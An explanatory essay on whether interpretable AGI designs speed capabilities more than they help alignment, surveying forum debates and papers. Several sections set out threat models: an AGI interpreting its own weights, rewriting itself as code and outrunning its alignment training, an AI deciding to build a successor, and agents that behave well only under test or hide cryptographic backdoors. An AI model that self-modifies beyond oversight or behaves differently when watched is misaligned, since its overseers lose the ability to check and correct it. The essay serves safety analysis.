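# Would interpretable AGI architectures speed up capabilities more than they help alignment?

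## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The strongest AI systems today rely on large neural networks, whose internal procedures come from training rather than human design. An interpretable architecture, by contrast, is designed so that people can understand its workings. Some AI safety researchers favour such designs because people could search them for dangerous goals and fix any they found. Others worry that people, or the AI itself, could use the same understanding to make the system more powerful quickly, before anyone knows how to make it safe.

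The dispute took this form on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. Johannes C. Mayer, an independent researcher in Germany, asked why nobody seemed to be building an AGI that its operators could understand by reading it. He had talked to roughly 20 to 40 alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, and the idea had never come up.

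Mayer's example was QuickSort, a standard procedure for sorting a list. QuickSort picks one element, moves the smaller elements to one side of it and the larger ones to the other, and then treats each side the same way. Anyone who reads the code can see that the output will hold exactly the elements of the input, because no step creates or deletes any. With more effort, a reader can also find the slow cases. If the program always picks the first element and the list is already sorted, one side is always empty, and a list of 1,000 elements takes 499,500 comparisons, while a shuffled one takes about 11,000. Mayer conjectured that some program that can be understood this way is also an AGI. It would be far larger but made of small components that a person could understand one at a time and then use to understand the bigger ones.

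A commenter replied that fewer than one in twenty of the software developers they had interviewed really understood QuickSort, including when it runs slowly. Mayer thought those developers had probably never tried, and that he could work out the slow cases from the code in about an hour. Both may be right, because readable code makes understanding possible but someone still has to study it. Studying an AGI would take much longer than an hour.

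Mayer had already raised two objections: the project might take so long that somebody else builds a dangerous AGI first, and if the code is easy to follow, any team member could recognise when it becomes an AGI, take it and act alone. The objection relevant here came from a commenter called mishka, who said that an AI of this kind is "more foomable" (forum slang for better able to improve itself very fast) because readable parts are easy to modify. mishka was thinking more of a population of AIs that change one another than of a single program rewriting itself, and allowed that people might also find such systems easier to steer. But according to *All of mishka's Comments + Replies*, if outsiders try to steer a self-modifying AI by forcing a property onto it, that property probably won't survive drastic changes for long.

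Mayer answered that opacity hurts alignment more than it hurts capabilities, since developers have steadily made networks more capable without knowing what algorithms the networks run. The two sides agree that understanding networks helps both alignment and capabilities, but disagree about which it helps more.

### Why a trained network is opaque

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a simple function. A common choice replaces negative totals with zero:

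h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Someone with white-box access (access to a network's weights and internal activity, not just its inputs and outputs) can print every weight and follow every multiplication and still not know what any of the numbers are for. Training starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts each one to reduce the network's error. Developers write this procedure but don't choose the algorithm that the trained weights carry out. They almost never understand that algorithm either, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025).

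Researchers who tried to write down what each neuron responds to found that single neurons are often "polysemantic", meaning that they respond to several different kinds of feature. Attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text, have the same problem. The parts in the engineer's diagram are therefore not the parts of the learned algorithm, and researchers have to find those parts before they can describe them.

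The algorithm may also be strange. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock with p hours. In code this takes one line, (a + b) % p. The network instead used a method based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in retrospect. Roughly, it treats a number a as the angle 2πka/p, for a few whole numbers k. It combines the angles for a and b using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y, then favours the answer c that makes cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), summed over the chosen k, as large as possible. That happens exactly when c is the right answer. In the discussion under *Goal: Understand Intelligence*, a later post setting out his research plan, Mayer says this algorithm would be harder to follow than the ordinary one even if somebody rewrote it in Python.

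The last obstacle is volume. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, asked Mayer to compare an image classifier with 100 million weights to one made of 5 million lines of Python with a million nonsense variable names. He considers the Python only slightly less inscrutable. Code removes the obstacle of format but not the other two.

### Readable by design, and readable after the fact

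Three rather different things go by the name of interpretable architecture.

Mayer wants plainly coded AI, a system written entirely or mostly as ordinary source code instead of as one large trained network. In his plan, the algorithms stay fixed and only the world model, the system's stored picture of how things are and what leads to what, changes. Byrnes put a dilemma to him. Either programmers type in facts such as "tires are black" by hand, as the Cyc project has tried to do, and there are far too many to enter, or a learning algorithm collects the facts and produces an enormous table of entries like "ENTITY 92852384 implies ENTITY 8593483 with probability 0.36". Mayer takes the second option. He says even such a table would be progress because people would know its structure. He also says that if they understand the code that builds the table well enough, they should be able to force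 the table into safer shapes, though he concedes that he doesn't yet know what those shapes are.

Byrnes also observes that language models already fit this description. Their training and the procedure that produces an answer are both legible code, and only the learned contents are inscrutable. If he is right, this is a problem for Mayer. In a plainly coded AGI, engineers could read the part they would want to improve, but a misaligned goal would be in the learned part, attached to entries nobody can read.

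Other researchers keep the neural network and constrain it so that people can understand more of how it works. To identify a bird's species, for example, a concept-bottleneck model first estimates properties that people have named, such as wing colour, and then uses only those estimates to choose the species. Sharkey and colleagues list several more designs, including Backpack language models, which give each word several sense vectors and add these up to make predictions, and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which learn simple curves that a person can plot. All such designs may perform worse than ordinary networks, or need more computing power to perform as well.

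A language-model agent calls a language model repeatedly and writes its plans and intermediate results in ordinary language or code, so people can read what passes between the steps. The model itself is as opaque as before, and its reasoning trace (the text it writes while working towards an answer) may leave out things that affected the answer.

In after-the-fact interpretability, researchers try to find out what an opaque network computes after it has been trained. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that looks for the network's internal algorithms. Most of the experimental evidence comes from this work, so it matters how much of that evidence applies to systems designed to be readable.

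Evidence from opaque networks about the consequences of understanding a system applies reasonably well to interpretable architectures. If researchers worked out an algorithm inside an opaque network and used it to build a better network, they could do the same with an algorithm that was legible from the start, and probably would more often. Evidence about how hard a system is to understand applies poorly. When a tool fails to find a hidden goal in an ordinary network, we can infer little about a system whose goals are written in a file, though we can infer a good deal about a coded system with an unlabelled world model. Studies of opaque networks provide no evidence about how much performance is lost by making a system readable, because analysing a finished network doesn't change its performance.

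*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* argues that findings about language models need not hold for AGI, just as nobody would study the hand-written computer opponents in 2000s shooting games to learn which algorithms language models run. This doesn't seem to justify ignoring current experiments, but it is a fair reason to distrust their exact numbers, especially those from very small readable systems.

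### Capabilities, alignment and the traffic between them

Capabilities are what an AI system can do, regardless of whether it does what people want. Finding security holes in software is a capability, whether the system reports the holes or exploits them. An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals that its developers or users intend. If a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass, a misaligned agent might delete the test, even if it is as skilled at programming as an aligned agent that would fix the bug.

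A capability externality is an increase in capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. For instance, a team looking for signs of deception might discover that a tenth of a network's computation contributes nothing, and other developers might then use this finding to train larger models on the same budget. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to predict its behaviour or achieve other practical goals with it. Their examples of such goals include more precise control and improved network design, so their definition already allows for overlap between safety and capabilities research.

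Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making further improvements. The important quantity is the size of each improvement relative to the one that made it possible. Suppose an AI finds a change that makes it 10 units better at AI research. If the better version can find only 5 more units, the next one 2.5 and so on, the gains shrink toward zero and the total approaches 20. If it can find 12, and the next one 14.4, the gains keep growing until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stops them. mishka's objection is, in effect, that readable parts raise this ratio.

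Self-interpretability is an AI system's ability to understand its own internal algorithms, which can differ from people's ability to understand them. *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* describes a hypothetical AGI that starts with an opaque architecture, figures out how its own network works, rewrites itself as code and then improves the code without expensive retraining. A reader of the post replied that alignment researchers who discuss interpretability usually mean interpretation by outside tools, and that developers would probably give an AGI those tools anyway if that made it more capable. Opaque designs may therefore give less protection against self-improvement than the objection implies.

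### What "outweigh" has to mean

Answering the question first requires estimating how much faster capabilities would advance than they would have otherwise. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”* separates improvements within the current way of building AI, such as better training settings, from the discovery of a new way. Its guess is that most interpretability research does little for the first kind, because developers try out changes faster than they could analyse them. It also notes a counterexample from the forum user habryka, that tools for visualising training often speed up this trial and error. Its view on the second kind is less certain.

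An interpretable AGI would be a new way of building AI, so its effect on the pace of capabilities research depends heavily on how well it would work. Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) concerned the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. One participant thought the fastest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and narrow algorithms, quite unlike anything a safety-minded designer would build from the ground up. If so, an interpretable design would lag behind opaque ones and speed up capabilities very little. Byrnes, by contrast, expects that Mayer's approach, if it worked at all, would need far less computing power than language models, probably by orders of magnitude. The objection that interpretable architectures would speed up capabilities depends on something like Byrnes's view being true.

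The next quantity is how much the risk from misalignment would fall, which is different from how useful the work would be to alignment researchers. Byrnes points out that if he posted the source code of a misaligned superintelligence on the internet tomorrow, alignment researchers would learn a great deal from it, but everyone would be doomed. Understanding a system also doesn't guarantee that it is safe. *Glass box learners want to be black box* asks whether even an elegant and deeply understood AGI would be safe. For the risk to fall, people have to find the misaligned goal and repair it, not merely hide it, before the system can do serious harm.

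It also matters who gets each effect. A developer that can read its own AGI makes that AGI safer, but a rival that copies the planning algorithm gets the extra capability and can leave out the checks. Byrnes adds that an AGI cheap enough to run almost anywhere would be much harder for governments to control. Mayer agrees, and answers that the developers should try extremely hard not to leak the code. His case therefore depends on secrecy as well as readability, and his own second objection, that a team member could steal the program, is a reason to doubt the secrecy would hold.

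The remaining question is how much lost time matters. A gain in speed is measured in months and a gain in safety as a lower probability of disaster, so comparing them requires an estimate of how much an extra month of preparation would lower that probability. The proponents' own argument suggests that it would do little while AI stays opaque, because alignment researchers can't make much progress in a month if they can't see what they are working on. Someone who expects more from laws, outside testing or better theory will value the same month more. Byrnes values it enough that he would have researchers solve alignment before they work on AGI capabilities of any kind, interpretable or not.

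## The argument that understanding an AI makes it easier to improve

Understanding an AI could speed up its improvement in three ways. Engineers who know why a part works can fix it or replace it with a better one. An AI that can read its own algorithms can improve itself in the same way. And an AI that has avoided building a more capable successor because it couldn't be sure the successor would share its goals may go ahead once it understands how to check.

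### Engineers who know why a part works

In the QuickSort example, a programmer who has found the slow case by reading the code can fix it by changing one line, so that the program picks a random element instead of the first. Someone who could only time the program would notice the slow lists but would have to guess how to fix the problem.

Faults like this are often hard to notice in trained networks, because training compensates for them. One developer spent days investigating a classifier's disappointing accuracy before finding a bug in the matrix multiplication routine. The developer hadn't realized that a network could learn to compensate for wrong arithmetic. Training methods can have similar hidden inefficiencies. Sharpness-aware minimization calculates two directions in which to adjust the weights, then discards the first. A user who understood the method saw that the first also held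 useful information, combined the two, and got better results with almost no extra computation.

In *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) argue that people can improve a system more easily when they understand it, as a better understanding of biology led to better medicine. They expect this to happen in several ways. Trying to make a network more interpretable might also make it more efficient. An explanation of how a network does something might give another researcher the idea for a new design. An interpretability tool might also speed up trial and error. If it shows whether a network has learned a particular concept, developers find out sooner whether a round of extra training has worked.

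When they wrote, they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, and of only two capabilities papers motivated by interpretability research. Most advances in capabilities had come from high-level insights and trial and error. Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher at MIT whose opinion they included, adds that methods for making networks easier to interpret usually make them worse at their task. If that also holds for AGI designs, developers who care only about performance will have little reason to copy the interpretable ones.

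A thin record of gains so far doesn't rule out a very large one, though. Hobbhahn and Chan point to superposition, a network's way of storing more features than it has neurons. A breakthrough in understanding it might make networks much easier to interpret and lead to architectures that need a tenth of the computing power. They think a few findings of this size will account for most of the effect, so a researcher who has published five minor results without harm can't conclude that a major one will be harmless too.

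The gain also depends on how much room there is for improvement. A list of 1,000 elements can be in 1,000! (1,000 × 999 × … × 1) different orders, and one comparison can at best halve the number of orders still possible. Any method that sorts by comparing elements therefore needs at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,530, comparisons on average. QuickSort already sorts a shuffled list in 11,000, so nobody will make it twice as fast by understanding it better. One contributor to Hobbhahn and Chan's post, who signed only as Lucius, sees little sign that current AI architectures are near their limit, since people found them mostly through "not-very-educated guesswork". If Lucius is right, engineers who understood these systems would find a lot to improve.

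### An AI that edits itself

The idea of an AI that works on its own code is older than today's language models. In *Levels of organization in general intelligence*, a book chapter written in 2002, Yudkowsky (2007) defines a seed AI as one "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement".

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligence that could make coordinated changes to its own design would have access to improvements that evolution never reached. Evolution works by small changes, each of which has to help on its own. DNA has 64 three-letter codes but uses them for only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Assigning a spare code to a new amino acid would let organisms build new proteins, but it would wreck any complex organism unless millions of other changes happened at once. Human programmers routinely make coordinated changes to software, but people can't make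 them to their own minds, because they can think about their thoughts but not about individual neurons.

He also expects an AI to have a natural advantage at the work. He compares human programmers, who have no sense organ for code, to blind painters. An AI with a built-in perception of code might program better than people before it matched them in general ability. It could then rewrite parts of its own code, and a more capable version could rewrite them again.

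But Yudkowsky says clearly that readable code isn't enough to start this process. An optimizing compiler, a program that translates code into faster machine instructions, can make itself faster by compiling its own source code. A second pass applies the same fixed routines and yields little or no further improvement. In his account, an AI stays at about this level until it has a good deal of general intelligence, and until then its programmers make nearly all the improvements. The chapter is a better guide to the idea's origins than to his current views, since Yudkowsky (2006), in a mailing-list message titled *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, said that many of his opinions had changed since he wrote it.

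In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) calls a method of creating intelligence extendible if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't obviously extendible, because getting better at conceiving children doesn't make the children more intelligent. Brain emulation, the close simulation of a brain in software, isn't obviously extendible either, because past a certain point a better simulation is only a more accurate copy of the same brain. Direct programming is extendible, since people can improve almost every program written so far.

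Chalmers also classes machine learning as extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. This matters for the dispute between Mayer and mishka because his reason for expecting a plainly coded AGI to soon lead to a better one also applies to an opaque network. He gives no reason to think the coded one would improve faster. He also doubts that anybody will reach human-level AI by direct programming.

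His argument for an intelligence explosion also requires a gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. He concedes that this may not hold, since each gain might be smaller than the one before. He also restates the argument without the word "intelligence", so that it applies to any ability that, when increased, helps a system create successors with still more of it. Programming ability is one candidate. Other abilities grow along with it only if they correlate with it. An AI that rewrites itself into a better programmer may well become a better scientist, but the argument doesn't guarantee that its developers become better at checking its goals.

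An AI might also be able to edit itself even if it isn't written as code. *Isn't mechinterp basically setting out to build tools for AI self-improvement?* gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's language model, deciding that it wants to be the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic had already made a version of Claude that was obsessed with the bridge by turning up one internal feature. In the example, Claude reads about this work, gets the tools and makes the same change to itself. The example is deliberately trivial, but an AI could in principle use any fine-grained control over a network to teach itself something more useful.

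The main reply is that an AI can improve itself without understanding its weights by working, as its developers do, on the code that defines the network's architecture, collects the training data and runs the training. Byrnes observes that this code is already legible. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* counts around 30 sublevels at which an AI might improve, from hardware through learning to its master algorithm, and suggests that returns shrink at each level but could multiply across levels. If each of 30 sublevels gave a 10% improvement, the total would be about 17-fold. Most of these improvements don't require an AI to understand its own weights, so opacity blocks fewer of them than the objection implies.

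Being able to read and edit a system's code makes each attempt to improve it faster and less expensive. A developer can run explicit code right after changing it, but has to train a network to see the full effect of a change to training code. Training the largest models costs tens of millions of dollars or more. Suppose a training cycle takes three months and makes a system 20% better. Four cycles would roughly double its performance in a year. If an AI could instead edit its code every day and gain 1% each time, it would be about 38 times better after a year. The daily gains would surely shrink, but even much smaller ones could add up to more than the training cycles provide.

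### Turning a network into code

*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* describes how an opaque AI might switch from training, which takes a lot of compute, to editing, which takes much less. Its author had taken down an earlier version after a reader warned that it might give someone the idea of letting an AGI study itself. The author published the longer version when OpenAI began using GPT-4 to interpret the much older GPT-2.

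In this argument, developers train an opaque AGI that is better than people in most fields, and they align it with training methods that don't require anyone to understand it. Once it can do good interpretability research, its developers let it study its own weights. After perhaps a couple of years, it works out which algorithms it thinks with and writes them down as code. It can then improve the code directly, using only its weights and "pen and paper" instead of the $100 billion supercomputer that trained it. The diminishing returns from training ever larger networks no longer hold it back. As it becomes more intelligent, it finds ways of pursuing its goals that the original alignment training never covered, so the training stops working and everybody dies.

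The author expects that the AGI could rewrite the parts of itself that do the thinking and leave others, such as whatever holds its preferences, as networks.

The author worries specifically about readable AIs that people "didn't get to design and explicitly align". People would design Mayer's plainly coded AGI, so they'd have a chance to align it that they don't have in the author's scenario. But it would start out in the readable form that the hypothetical AGI needs years of research to reach. The author wants laboratories to stop AIs from examining their own weights, and hopes for a "sweet spot" where people understand enough to detect deceit but an AI doesn't understand enough to convert itself.

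The post lists eight assumptions, which are not equally plausible.

1. **Explicit algorithms can do what a network does.** In one sense this is trivial, because a network is already a long list of multiplications. The useful version needs something shorter and better organised. The author relies on the small network that learned modular addition: someone who works out what it is doing can replace the whole thing with a line of code. A reader with long experience of neural networks answered that nobody knows a route for doing this in general. *The Story So Far*, a more recent account of interpretability research, supports the reader. It describes researchers giving up hope of a single technique that would let them actually understand networks.

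2. **Algorithms are easier to reason about than weights.** This is true of QuickSort. It is less obviously true of Byrnes's 5 million lines of Python with meaningless variable names, and an AGI might find weights less confusing than people do.

3. **Designed intelligence can go far beyond deep learning.** Training has to reach an algorithm by small steps, each of which works a little better than the one before. The author compares this to evolution, which never gave animals steel bones because no useful intermediate stage leads to them. It's a good reason to think that better algorithms exist. Whether anyone can find them is another matter, and the author concedes that no hand-written program comes close even to GPT-2.

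4. **Each improvement can lead to a larger one.** Nobody knows. Compilers and sorting procedures show that even perfectly readable programs can run out of improvements quickly, but neither has any general intelligence to apply to the problem.

5. **An AI's capabilities carry over to new situations better than its alignment does.** The same reader replied that an AGI with good goals would want to keep them while it improved, so the result would be a benevolent superintelligence that arrives sooner. That reply works if the AGI really has those goals. It fails if training only taught the AGI to behave well in the situations that its developers thought of.

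6. **Interpreting an AGI wouldn't teach people much about how to align it.** The author admits that this may be wrong and adopts it out of caution. A commenter asked whether people could at least detect bad goals as they formed. The author doubts it, because a network probably has no place where its goals are written down. If a plainly coded AGI did state its goals explicitly, this assumption would be much weaker for it.

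7. **Powerful AGIs will be widespread before people solve interpretability or alignment.** The slow progress of interpretability makes this plausible for opaque networks. Mayer's proposal is an attempt to make it false by starting with something readable.

8. **Explicit algorithms would run efficiently on near-future hardware.** The author calls this "maybe my shakiest hypothesis", because graphics chips are already extremely good at multiplying matrices.

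The last assumption matters because the conversion is pointless if the resulting program is too slow. A graphics chip gets its speed by doing the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. Explicit code tends to branch, doing different things in different cases, which leaves much of the chip idle. If the code needs a fiftieth of the operations but uses only a fiftieth of the chip's capacity, it runs no faster than the network did.

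It also matters how much of the network an AI could usefully convert. If a share p of the running time goes on convertible parts, and conversion makes those parts s times faster, then

total speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose s is 1,000. If p is 20%, the whole system becomes only 1.25 times as fast. If p is 95%, it becomes almost 20 times as fast. The author and the experienced reader disagree mainly about p. The reader thinks that arithmetic is a special case because people know exactly how it works, whereas most thinking depends on a huge number of loose associations. Planning is a mixture of the two. An AI that plans by searching through possible moves could run the search as ordinary code, but the search is useless without good guesses about which moves are promising, and those come from a large network.

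Knowledge of the world is particularly hard to compress. If a table holds 100 million facts, each of which could take any of 1,000 values, and none can be predicted from the others, each fact needs about 10 bits. The table then needs about a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, whether an AI stores it in weights or in Python code. Real facts are partly predictable from each other, so they can be stored in less space, but finding and using those regularities is most of what a trained network already does.

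The reader also objects that networks keep learning. Converting a network into fixed code may make it run faster, but it gives up an efficient way of improving the network, which is a bad trade wherever there is more to learn. The author answered that the post was about converting what a network has already learned, and that somebody may well discover a better learning algorithm too. That is possible, but until it happens, the AGI would have to keep a network for learning and convert the new results each time, which would bring back some of the computation that training requires.

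An AI would probably gain most by converting the parts that do arithmetic, search and similar well-defined jobs. It can get those gains without understanding itself, by calling a calculator or writing an ordinary program. For conversion to cause a sudden jump in capabilities, a large part of general reasoning would also have to be compact, and the modular addition example is too simple to show whether it is.

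### The brake on building a successor

People worry about building an AI more capable than themselves because it may not share their goals. An AI that considers building a more capable AI has the same problem. Peter Salib, a legal scholar, has argued that, for this reason, AI will not want to improve itself. Chalmers's argument for an intelligence explosion holds only in the absence of "defeaters", one of which is that a system able to build a better one is disinclined to do so.

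An AI might decide not to build a successor if it doubts that the successor would share its goals. Suppose it expects a successor with the same goals to achieve m times as much as it could alone, and a successor with different goals to achieve nothing it values. If p is the probability that the successor shares its goals, building one is worthwhile when p × m is greater than 1. With m = 4, p must be above 25%. If the AI would have to train an opaque network, it might put p at 10% and decide to wait. If it could edit its own readable code and check that the part containing its goals hadn't changed, it might put p at 90% and build the successor.

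*AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* expects conversion into code to release the brake in this way. But this step fits badly with the sixth assumption above. If fully interpreting a mind doesn't show people how to align it, it's not obvious why it would show the AGI how to keep an edited version of itself aligned. One possible answer is that keeping existing goals through a small edit is easier than giving a mind new ones. That seems right, but then people with the same access to the code could also check whether goals survived an edit. They would still need to have put the right goals there to begin with.

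The risk that a successor won't share its goals may do little to deter even an opaque AI from building one. In the model, if a successor would achieve 20 times as much, the AI needs only a 5% chance that it shares the goals, so the AI that put p at 10% would build it without any interpretability. An AI that expects people to shut it down soon, or expects a rival to build a successor first, has little to lose by taking the risk. Some AIs may not mind if their goals change. Others may find it easier to align a successor than people would, because they know their own goals and a successor trained in a similar way may resemble them more than it resembles a human.

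A cautious AI could also choose improvements that don't change its goals, such as buying more hardware or learning more facts. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* predicts that AIs will prefer gradual changes to revolutionary ones. And an AI's reluctance matters only if the AI makes the decision. A company can train a more capable model even if the current model has concerns about its successor.

Removing the brake isn't always bad. If people would endorse the AI's goals, they would want it to be able to pass them on reliably. The danger is an AI that can preserve bad goals that the people responsible for it haven't noticed. An interpretable architecture makes it easier both for the AI to preserve its goals and for people to notice them, and it isn't clear from this argument alone which effect is larger.

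### Whether the two benefits grow together

Hobbhahn and Chan think that interpretability's usefulness for capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for alignment, because better tools give more insight, which people can use for either. They infer that interpretability may have done little for capabilities so far only because it isn't good enough yet.

A commenter on their post goes further, arguing that there is a "roughly proportional relationship" between how well people understand a network and how well they can both align it and improve it. The commenter thinks few deep insights would help with only one of the two. "It's all one tech tree", the commenter writes, using the gaming term for a chart of which inventions lead to which. Physicists couldn't have learned the quantum mechanics needed for nuclear reactors without learning what they needed for bombs.

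The commenter is probably Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher who later contributed to the survey by Sharkey and colleagues. The commenter sets the same unusual standard of understanding as Lucius does in the post. There, Lucius says that aligning language models probably requires understanding them well enough to write one by hand in the programming language C, without any training, that performs about as well as GPT-2. The commenter asks for the same with AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and says that interpretability that falls far short of this is quite safe to publish but doesn't help much with alignment.

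The proportionality claim is hard to test. Its supporters expect both benefits to be small now and large later, so the lack of capability gains to date is no evidence against it. They base this expectation mostly on how other sciences developed.

Even if the claim is true, it doesn't settle which effect matters more. Let u be the amount of understanding that researchers gain. Suppose each unit of it brings AGI forward by a months and directly lowers the risk of disaster by b percentage points, and each lost month of preparation raises the risk by t points. The overall reduction in risk is

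u × (b − a × t)

Suppose a is 2 months and b is 1 point. If a month of preparation is worth 0.2 points, each unit of understanding lowers the risk by 0.6 points. If a month is worth 1 point, each unit raises the risk by 1 point. Under strict proportionality, increasing u makes the effect larger but never changes its sign, and someone would still have to estimate a, b and t to find out whether understanding is good or bad.

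Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the benefits to alignment and capabilities would be "pretty correlated" if people really understood these systems, but he still thinks interpretability is far better on balance than most capabilities research. Another commenter suggests that the same benefit might matter more to interpretability because far fewer people work on it than on capabilities. If 50 people worked on interpretability and 5,000 on capabilities, a discovery that saved each group ten person-years would save interpretability researchers 20% of their yearly effort and capabilities researchers 0.2%.

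James Payor, who also commented on the post, points out that if researchers produce more understandable components and someone builds an AGI out of them, people still don't understand the AGI. The better components make the whole system more capable whether or not anyone understands how they interact. Mayer's plan would avoid this problem if people could follow the design from the smallest pieces up to the complete system, but the problem would remain if a rival copied only some of the pieces.

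The ratio probably also differs between kinds of research. Hobbhahn and Chan think that methods for detecting something inside a network carry less risk than basic insights into how networks work, because such methods rarely suggest a new architecture. The "tech tree" commenter agrees that some insights may help one side a bit more, but doubts that anyone could identify them in advance and expects that people would often learn which they were only years after publication.

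The timing of the benefits may matter more than their eventual size. The same commenter suspects that pointing a powerful AI at a chosen goal is harder than building one, so anyone who solves alignment will have learned most of what it takes to build a strong AGI along the way. People would then know how to build the AGI for a while before they knew how to align it, even if capabilities and alignment eventually benefited equally. The "sweet spot" in *AGI-Automated Interpretability is Suicide* depends on the opposite order, in which people can detect deception well before anyone, human or AI, can rewrite the system. Both could be true, because detecting deception may take much less understanding than building a better AI, while repairing an AI's goals may take much more.

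## The argument that misalignment cannot be found or repaired without understanding

Developers find out whether an AI does what they want mostly by testing it. Supporters of interpretable architectures think tests won't be enough for an AGI, and that some extra speed is a fair price for being able to read the system. Their argument has four steps:

1. Good behaviour in tests is compatible with several different goals.
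2. To find out which of these goals a system has, people have to look at the mechanism behind the behaviour.
3. To repair a bad goal, they have to locate the part responsible.
4. To check the repair, they need more than renewed good behaviour, since the system passed its tests before the repair too.

### One fault, from test to repair

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known experiment that illustrates the first step. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game and rewarded it only for getting the coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

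Suppose that somebody had written this agent as ordinary code, with one line that sets its target. The line could read "target = coin" or "target = end of level". As long as the coin is at the end of every level, both programs do the same thing. Bayes' rule gives the odds between them after testing:

P(coin | tests) / P(end | tests) = [P(tests | coin) / P(tests | end)] × [P(coin) / P(end)]

An agent with either goal would get a perfect score, so the first bracket equals 1. A tester who starts out thinking the two goals are equally likely should still think so after 1,000 levels, or a million.

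Anyone who reads the line can see which goal the agent has, but the researchers found out without reading it, by moving the coin, so the second step is too strong. A test can tell two goals apart if someone thinks of a situation in which they lead to different actions. The agent might also be looking for yellow objects, round objects, or the last object in the level. If testers list ten such explanations, they may need only four well-designed levels to find the right one, because each level can rule out half of those that remain. But they can't rely on any level to rule out an explanation that nobody has listed.

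Testing also requires the agent to behave in the test as it would elsewhere. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, point out that every experimental test relies on the test situations resembling the real ones. A system that can spot the difference could behave well only while being tested. They also mention that a network could contain a planted backdoor that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. In ordinary code, such a backdoor might calculate a 256-bit fingerprint of each input and compare it with a stored value. Random testing would practically never find the matching input. Someone reading the code couldn't work out that input either, but would see the comparison and could delete it.

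A programmer can repair the coin agent by changing one line. A developer with an opaque network can instead retrain it on levels with the coin in different places, so a repair doesn't always require locating the fault. But retraining can fail, or replace one wrong goal with another. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe a similar experiment in which agents learned to go to the upper right corner of a maze instead of to the cheese. The problem partly remained even when the researchers sometimes put the cheese elsewhere during training.

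Suppose the retrained agent then collects the coin on 1,000 new levels. If it still goes wrong on one level in 10,000, it has a 90% chance of passing all these tests. With the coded agent, a programmer can check that no other line changes the target and that every movement depends on the target. This check also covers levels nobody has tried.

The argument matters little for an agent in a video game, because developers can watch it fail and try again. It becomes serious when the AI can recognise tests and its first real failure might be too damaging to learn from. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI testing with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theory of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. AI developers may need a theory more than bridge builders did, because an AI, unlike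 a bridge, could behave differently while being inspected.

### Reviewing an AI while people build it

This argument could also support mechanistic interpretability, but some researchers prefer readable designs because analysing a finished network tends to leave part of it unexplained. If researchers can explain 95% of a network's behaviour, a bad goal could still be in the other 5%. A goal that affects behaviour only in rare situations is especially likely to be there, since leaving it out hardly changes how well the explanation fits. In ordinary code, the parts have names, and a reader can at least know that they have the whole program.

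Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, working at the Centre pour la sécurité de l'IA, proposed Constructability, an approach that would let people see every change before it becomes part of the AI. Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights without anyone reviewing the adjustments. In Constructability, a language model instead writes each change as a pull request, a proposed software edit that others can examine and reject. Automated tests and simulations check the edit, then people and other models review it.

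To build a Go player this way, developers would first use an existing Go program to find the move that lost a game. A language model would explain what the player should have done, and another would turn the explanation into code.

Their best precedent is Stockfish, a chess program that originally didn't use deep learning. By their count, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 between versions 1.0 and 10, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. With that gap, version 10 would take about 99% of the points in a match against version 1.0. This shows that a readable program can become much stronger without getting longer. In 2020, though, its developers added a neural network.

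An AGI would need to know far more than the simple rules of chess, but Gédéon and Segerie argue that human knowledge is finite. Someone who learned a new concept every minute for 20 years would learn about 10 million. At ten lines of code each, these would take 100 million lines, about as many as Apple's macOS. The ten-line figure is the weak point, because even "petal" took a small neural network in their own flower-recognising prototype. They say a central crux is whether plain code, or code with a few small networks, could ever match systems like AlphaZero or GPT-2.

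Their safety case also depends on much more than readable code. A powerful language model that is still opaque has to write the code, so they would confine the model and let only the audited program out. They would test that program heavily, following the example of the database SQLite, which has 590 lines of tests for every line of code. They would also remove dangerous skills before release and allow no learning afterwards. They would build many narrow systems, such as one that washes dishes and one that walks the dog, because they consider a fully autonomous AGI too dangerous even if people can read it. The plan needs an international agreement to keep powerful AIs inside laboratories, which they admit seems very unstable. They think their argument for feasibility is stronger than their argument for safety.

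### Readable theories and checkable proofs

In Constructability, people are supposed to read the code that makes the decisions. Two other proposals leave much or all of the decision-making opaque and make something else readable.

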